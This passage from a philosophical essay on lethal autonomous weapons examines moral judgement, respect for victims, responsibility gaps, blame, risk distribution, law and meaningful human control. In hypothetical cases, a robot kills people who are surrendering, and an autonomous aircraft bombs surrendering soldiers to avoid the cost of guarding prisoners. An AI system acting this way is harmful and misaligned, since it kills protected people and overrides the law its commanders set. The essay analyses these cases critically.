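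Trained models make the third premise doubtful. McDowell was writing about principles that people can state and apply, and nobody wrote down the principle by which a language model connects a waved shirt with surrender. A neural network does perform fixed calculations on billions of numbers, and one could save the argument by counting every calculation as a rule. But the second premise would then be a much stronger claim, and anyone who thinks a computer could in principle imitate the brain would have to conclude that people lack moral judgement too.

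Purves and his co-authors can reply that judgement takes more than correct verdicts. They think it also takes abilities that robots cannot have, such as moral imagination and perceiving a fact as a moral consideration. But if a robot reached the right verdicts without these abilities, their absence would matter only because of how it reached them. So the plausible form of the objection does not rule out learned systems. How often these systems reach the right verdicts in new situations is an empirical question, and the experiments with language models are not reassuring.

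### Does it matter why the robot fires?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raise another objection, which applies even to a robot whose decisions are always correct. They hold that anyone who kills in war should do so for the right reasons. A robot has no reasons of its own, so they conclude that its killings are morally deficient in at least one respect.

They compare it with a racist who enlists because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys the laws of war and shoots only lawful targets, yet most people would object to sending him. The comparison is imperfect, because the racist has bad reasons and the robot has none. A soldier who feels nothing about killing is a closer match, and many people would hesitate to send him too. But part of their hesitation is surely a fear that he will break the rules when nobody is watching, and that fear would not apply to a robot that reliably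 followed them.

The strongest reply is that the victims' lives matter more than the motives of whoever kills them. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters soldiers wrongly kill three people and robots wrongly kill one. An army that chose soldiers because of the reasons they act on would accept two more wrongful deaths. Purves and his co-authors allow that a large enough improvement could outweigh their objection. So if robots did much better than soldiers, the objection would be a reason for regret but probably not for a ban. If robots and soldiers did about equally well, the objection could reasonably decide the matter in favour of soldiers.

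### Respect for the person killed

Sparrow's 2016 objection concerns the victim. He builds it on *War and Massacre*, a 1972 article by the philosopher Thomas Nagel:

1. Even in war, anyone who attacks a person must treat that person as a human being who might have a right not to be attacked.
2. This requires a relationship between two people, the attacker and the target.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, no person decides that this individual should die.
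4. So the relationship is missing, and the attack is wrong however accurate the weapon is.

This argument applies to correct shots as well as mistakes. Even if the man at the bridge really were attacking, it would be wrong for the robot to shoot him on its own.

Sparrow himself finds a weakness in the third premise. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If people who use these weapons can still stand in the right relationship to their victims, so can an officer who sends out a robot, because the robot is the tool with which he kills. Sparrow replies that the more advocates praise a machine's complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the machine merely carries out an officer's intention. But he accepts that some autonomous weapons under development will have no agency,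 so the argument needs another basis for these.

Sparrow finds a basis for the case against autonomous weapons in convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and societies differ on which acts express contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to robots that may kill people. He takes this to mean that most people think such killing treats its victims like vermin, and considers that enough to justify a treaty. He admits that this makes the case weaker than critics of these weapons might like.

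Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, expect the convention to change. They point out that shoppers were reluctant to use self-checkout machines at first but soon got used to them, and that hardly anyone now regards artillery as disrespectful, though it kills from a distance. Nagel also accepted that convention partly determines what counts as an insult.

Familiarity doesn't always have this effect. Armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, and governments banned its use in 1925. Sparrow also has to show that the hostility in the survey is about respect. People may instead expect robots to make terrible mistakes, in which case good test results could change their minds. The argument from respect therefore gives some support to a ban on targeting people, for as long as the convention lasts, but it has little force against a gun that shoots down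 missiles.

### If robots would kill fewer innocents

The comparative case for robots rests on the moral premise that an army should use whichever lawful means of fighting kills fewer innocent people, and the empirical premise that robots would kill fewer than soldiers do in the same conditions. Arkin defends both premises and thinks robots will eventually do better than soldiers by this measure in narrow missions.

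Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) go much further in *The Future of War*. They argue that once the technology is good enough, armies should withdraw human soldiers from combat and use only robots programmed to behave ethically. Part of their argument comes from Joseph Nadeau, who claimed that only androids can be ethical. In his view, an agent is responsible only if it acts freely, and it acts freely only if it has reasons before it acts. He argued that people rarely do, since some psychologists think they make up their reasons afterwards, while a robot that runs on a neural network or a theorem prover always does.

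This argument proves too much, because if people almost never act for reasons, the engineers who build the robot and the lawmakers who regulate it are not responsible for what they do either. It also treats any internal cause of a decision as a reason. A thermostat turns on the heating because of its temperature reading, but nobody thinks this makes the thermostat free. The conclusion is also less striking than it sounds, because Umbrello and colleagues use "ethical" to mean only that the robot follows the laws of war and its rules of engagement. They would program nothing beyond these, partly because philosophers cannot agree on a moral theory. In the survey they cite, about 25% favoured duty-based ethics, 23% consequentialism and 18% virtue ethics.

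Sparrow rejects the moral premise that a robot need only do better than human soldiers. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others usually kill three. Sparrow thinks the right standard is no such killings at all, even though human soldiers seldom meet it. In his view, only someone who cares only about the number of deaths would be satisfied with a robot that did somewhat better.

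This is right about the soldier, but a commander's position is different. Whether he sends soldiers or robots, he can expect some innocent people to die. If that is enough to forbid the robots, it also seems to forbid the soldiers. Sparrow can reply that each soldier is at least able to refrain from every wrongful killing, but this is little comfort to a civilian who is more likely to die if soldiers are sent.

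Some defenders appeal to the wishes of the civilians. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams, who argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow answers that such a preference is hardly consent, because they may have done nothing to bring the war to their villages and the attacker offers them only a choice between two threats.

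### What is known about the empirical premise

Nobody has shown that robots kill fewer innocent people than soldiers in comparable conditions, because nobody has measured the rate for either. Umbrello and colleagues set technical feasibility aside and argue only that such robots would be desirable if they worked. They point out that computerised weapons already hit their targets more accurately than people can. But accurate aim makes a robot more dangerous to a surrendering man if it mistakes him for an attacker.

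The premise is most plausible where targets are machines and civilians are rare. Sparrow, though he wants a ban, thinks that in submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on tanks within a limited area, robots might distinguish lawful targets more reliably than people do. He doubts that they could recognise a crew that had surrendered or a ship too badly damaged to fight. Because there are fewer civilians to save in these settings, the potential benefit is much smaller than in towns, where the evidence for the premise is weakest.

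A lower error rate might not reduce deaths. If robots made half as many mistakes per attack but an army attacked three times as often, wrongful deaths would rise by 50%. Critics fear something like this, because leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may go to war more readily. Lin and colleagues reply that better armour and longer-range missiles also reduce the risk to one side, and nobody concludes that armies should go back to bayonets. Their reply shows that the problem is not unique to robots, but it leaves open whether robots would save lives overall.

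### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Suppose the robot in the bridge case mistakes the man with the rifle for an attacker and opens fire, killing him and the wounded man he is supporting. All three people were trying to surrender.

The best-known argument that nobody could fairly answer for such deaths comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. In his own example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He argues as follows:

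1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes. The army owes this to the people it kills and to their families.
2. The programmers cannot answer for them if they warned the army that the robot might attack the wrong people, or if it has learned to behave in ways they could not predict.
3. The commander cannot answer for them if the robot really chooses its own targets, because he did not control the choice.
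4. The robot cannot answer for them. Holding someone responsible makes sense only if punishment is possible, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished.
5. So armies should not use such robots.

Sparrow accepts that any war will involve accidental deaths for which nobody is responsible, but his first premise concerns weapons that typically cause such deaths. He also accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like artillery, where the officer who orders the fire takes responsibility for shells that land in the wrong place. A gap in responsibility opens as weapons become more autonomous. He compares these more autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make real decisions that their commanders do not fully control but are too young to bear full responsibility.

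This gap in responsibility is hardest to close in novel situations. Suppose a robot mishandles the surrender of people carrying a wounded man. If the designers had considered such a case, investigators could find out whether they chose a bad rule, the robot failed to follow a good one, or the commander sent it somewhere the rule did not fit. But if nobody had considered it, there may be no decision about it to criticise. The designers can say they warned of unforeseen situations, and the commander can say he had no reason to expect this one.

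Both excuses are weaker than they sound. People can foresee that a novel situation will arise without knowing what it will be. At the invented rate used earlier, a roaming robot has a 26% chance of meeting at least one in six hours. A commander who knows this cannot say he had no warning, although he may still have had good reason to think the robot would hold fire.

Sparrow's argument also rules out the programmer and the commander one at a time, which shows at most that neither bears all the responsibility. Civil courts often divide responsibility, and Lin and colleagues give the example of one party being 10% responsible for a harm and another 90%. Responsibility for the deaths at the bridge might be divided among the officer who declared the area free of civilians, the company that made the recognition software, the testers who never staged a surrender, and the commander who relied on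 them all. But each share may be too small for a criminal conviction.

### Blaming the machine

People sometimes blame machines. Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* describes a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett in which 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for wrong decisions. In one scenario, the computer had given patients too much radiation. Kim and Hinds found in 2006 that people blamed a delivery robot more for its errors when it decided on its own whether to continue than when it asked for confirmation.

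People's tendency to blame robots could lead them to hold the commander less responsible than they should. Hellström suggests using research on this tendency to design military robots that people are less inclined to blame.

The law already punishes one kind of non-human agent, the corporation, though Edward Thurlow, an 18th-century Lord Chancellor, reportedly complained that it had "no soul to damn and no body to kick". Fines work because corporations exist to make money. Lin and colleagues doubt that punishment would work on robots, which have no similar stake in anything a court could take away. Destroying a robot after a wrongful killing may prevent another death, as putting down a dangerous dog may, but it would not punish the robot for the first one.

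### The robot chooses means, never ends

Lin and colleagues answer Sparrow with what they call a "slave morality". The robot may choose how to achieve its goals and learn better ways to do so, but it can never choose the goals. Its commanders set them, and learning cannot change the part of the program that contains the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

Such a robot lacks autonomy in Immanuel Kant's sense, which includes choosing one's own ends. A soldier who says he was only following orders has a poor excuse because he could have refused, but the robot could disobey only by mistake, so it cannot be at fault. The commander had a choice, and under both ethics and military law, people are responsible for the tools they choose. Lin and colleagues make an exception when the commander did not know about deliberate misprogramming or faulty manufacture, and blame the programmer or manufacturer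 instead.

The robot at the bridge kept its assigned goals, which were to hold the bridge and obey the law, but it mistook a surrender for an attack. On this view, the commander answers for the deaths unless the recognition software was defective. That exception is a serious complication, because software that makes such a mistake may well count as defective. Its makers would reply that it met its specification, which did not mention groups with a wounded man.

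The distinction between means and ends also becomes unclear when a robot learns. Suppose engineers fix the rule "never attack anyone who is surrendering" but let the robot learn what surrender looks like. If it comes to treat a waved shirt as a trick, the rule no longer protects people who surrender that way, even though its wording is the same. To prevent this, engineers would have to fix how the robot recognizes surrender as well as the rule.

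More fundamentally, slave morality explains why nobody should blame the robot, but not why it is always fair to blame the commander. Sparrow objected that the commander does not control the robot's choice, and that remains true even if the robot chooses only the means. Someone who chooses a tool carelessly is blameworthy. But if the robot had an excellent record and the commander followed every instruction, punishing him would come close to punishing him for bad luck.

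### A fair distribution of risk

Simpson and Müller deny that child soldiers create a responsibility gap. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings they carried out, as are the adults who helped him. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, as is sending a learner driver out alone. An army is likewise negligent if it deploys a robot that is not quite competent.

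Simpson and Müller do think a different gap exists. In their example, a road bridge collapses. The driver is to blame if he took a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit, and the engineer is to blame if the concrete contained too much sand. But nobody is to blame if the cause was rainfall that comes once in 300 years, and building for it would have wasted resources needed elsewhere. Regulators have to decide how reliable a bridge must be, which Simpson and Müller call the tolerance level.

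For a military robot, regulators would set the level and test for it, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the robot only in the conditions the level covers. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part and the robot still killed an innocent person, nobody would be to blame, though someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company may when a properly tested medicine harms a patient.

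This is acceptable only if regulators may permit some wrongful killings, so Simpson and Müller need to explain why civilians should accept the risk. Saying that fewer people will die in total is not enough for them, because a policy can reduce the total by sacrificing a minority. They illustrate this with a population of 20 million in which each person starts with a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 people can be expected to die:

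| Policy | Who faces which risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | Everyone: 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million people: 1 in 19 million; the other 1 million: 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million people: none; the other 10 million: 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| H | Everyone: 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Policy G is unequal but makes nobody worse off. Policy H would be fairer, but Simpson and Müller think robots cannot achieve it, because robots remove the risk to one side's soldiers and leave some risk to the other side's civilians. Using robots can therefore resemble policy G, and the civilians have no good reason to object as long as their own risk falls.

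Let *r*₁ be the civilians' risk of unjust death from an all-human force, and *r*₂ their risk from a force that includes robots. Simpson and Müller set two conditions for using the robots:

- *r*₂ < *r*₁
- *r*₂ is as low as is technologically feasible.

This improves on the simple comparative case because it rules out saving soldiers' lives by putting enemy civilians at greater risk. But it depends on the same unproven empirical premise, and Simpson and Müller call the relation between the two risks "a deep and difficult question". They expect robots to meet the conditions first in places with few civilians, such as under water, and against armoured vehicles.

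Their principle is also stricter than a test of average performance. If a robot makes fewer mistakes than soldiers overall but usually shoots people who surrender while helping a wounded companion, those people are in the position of the unlucky million under policy F. Regulators would therefore have to check *r*₂ separately for such groups.

On this account, someone may well be to blame for the deaths at the bridge. The commander is to blame if the robot was licensed only for ground that soldiers controlled and he sent it out relying on a declaration, and the regulators are if they approved it without any surrender trials. If all of them met their obligations, the survivor will learn that his friends were wrongly killed but that nobody did anything wrong. Sparrow would call this a failure to respect the dead. Simpson and Müller can answer that families already hear the same thing after a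 bridge collapses in an extraordinary flood, though that answer is less comforting when the army meant the machine to kill.

### What the law can do

International criminal law has a doctrine of command responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, holds a commander responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

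The doctrine fits robots badly because it holds a commander responsible for other people's crimes, and a robot cannot commit a crime because it has no criminal intent. Even if courts treated the robot as a subordinate, the commander at the bridge had no particular reason to know that it was about to shoot people who were surrendering. But if he sent the same robot out the day after the deaths without having anyone examine it, he could hardly deny knowing the danger.

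Prosecutors could instead charge him with committing the crime himself, using the robot as his weapon. The charge would work if he knew the robot shot people who surrendered and sent it where people were likely to surrender. Conviction is harder if he merely took a risk. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that recklessness could be enough for some unlawful attacks, but the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Ordinary carelessness is not enough under either, although a national military court may punish it as negligence or dereliction of duty.

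Civil law requires less. Lin and colleagues explain that a manufacturer is negligent if it fails to warn of a known danger or to take reasonable care against a foreseeable one. Manufacturers often defend themselves by showing that they followed industry standards, but makers of combat robots have almost no such standards yet.

In practice, however, victims of war can seldom use these rules. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, relatives sued the United States and companies that worked on the ship's Aegis combat system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the law does not allow such claims over combat activities. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

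State responsibility could fill part of the gap. Under international law, a state is already responsible for violations by its armed forces, and nobody has to prove that a particular officer was at fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states pay on this basis for serious violations by their autonomous weapons. The families at the bridge would receive compensation and perhaps an explanation, but they would not see anyone punished, so this would not satisfy Sparrow.

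### Better judgement, less foresight

These replies work best for simple robots. Hellström points out that a landmine is fully autonomous, since nobody decides when it explodes. But it can do only one thing, in response to one kind of event. He uses the term "autonomous power" for the range and complexity of what a machine can do by itself, and a mine has very little. The soldier who lays it therefore knows what it will do to anyone who steps on it, and can answer for that.

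Giving a robot more general judgement may prevent some wrongful deaths, but it also makes the remaining ones harder to foresee:

| How the robot decides | What its commander can foresee | Who answers if it shoots the three people |
|---|---|---|
| It fires at anyone armed in the area | It will shoot armed people, including some who are surrendering | The commander, for a predictable result |
| It holds fire unless it has strong grounds to shoot | It will usually hold fire when the scene is strange, but it may be confident and wrong | The commander or the testers, if they ignored evidence of such errors |
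| It weighs each situation with general moral judgement | Only how well it has done in other situations | Possibly nobody, if its record was good |

The robot in the first row leaves no doubt about who is responsible, but it is the worst one for the people at the bridge. Clear responsibility is therefore not enough reason to choose a simple robot. The robot's use must also be restricted to keep it away from people it would wrongly shoot.

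### Meaningful human control

Many people hope to resolve this tension by requiring "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Having a person approve every shot may not provide such control. Sparrow noted in 2007 that a fighter pilot who relies on software to tell friend from foe may press the button without really making the decision. An operator who sees only the label "combatant" is in much the same position.

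In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account of meaningful human control, with two conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, which they call tracking. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot.

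This account shows why the tension is hard to remove. If a commander wants to obey the law, a robot that recognises surrender tracks the commander's reasons better than one that shoots everyone carrying a rifle. But if the robot recognises surrender through a network that nobody understands, tracing becomes harder.

Diplomats have recently tried to meet both conditions by limiting how the weapons are used. The experts' draft of December 2025 has a clause against weapons that change their own missions, which is close to the fixed ends that Lin and colleagues proposed. But the elements adopted in September 2026 leave out predictability, explainability and traceability. Without these, a state could call an officer responsible for a robot even though he could not have known what it would do.

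A more promising approach is to make the robot's fallback predictable, even when its judgement is not. The commander at the bridge has to know from trials how reliably the robot holds fire in unfamiliar situations, and how often it mistakes a surrender for an attack. He does not have to foresee three people, a rifle and a shirt. If the robot fired in one of every ten staged surrenders and he sent it anyway, he should answer for the deaths. If it had held fire in 300 varied surrender trials and he had used it only in approved conditions, it would be unfair to punish him. The army would still owe the families compensation and an honest account of what the robot did, and it should withdraw every robot running the same software until engineers have found the fault.
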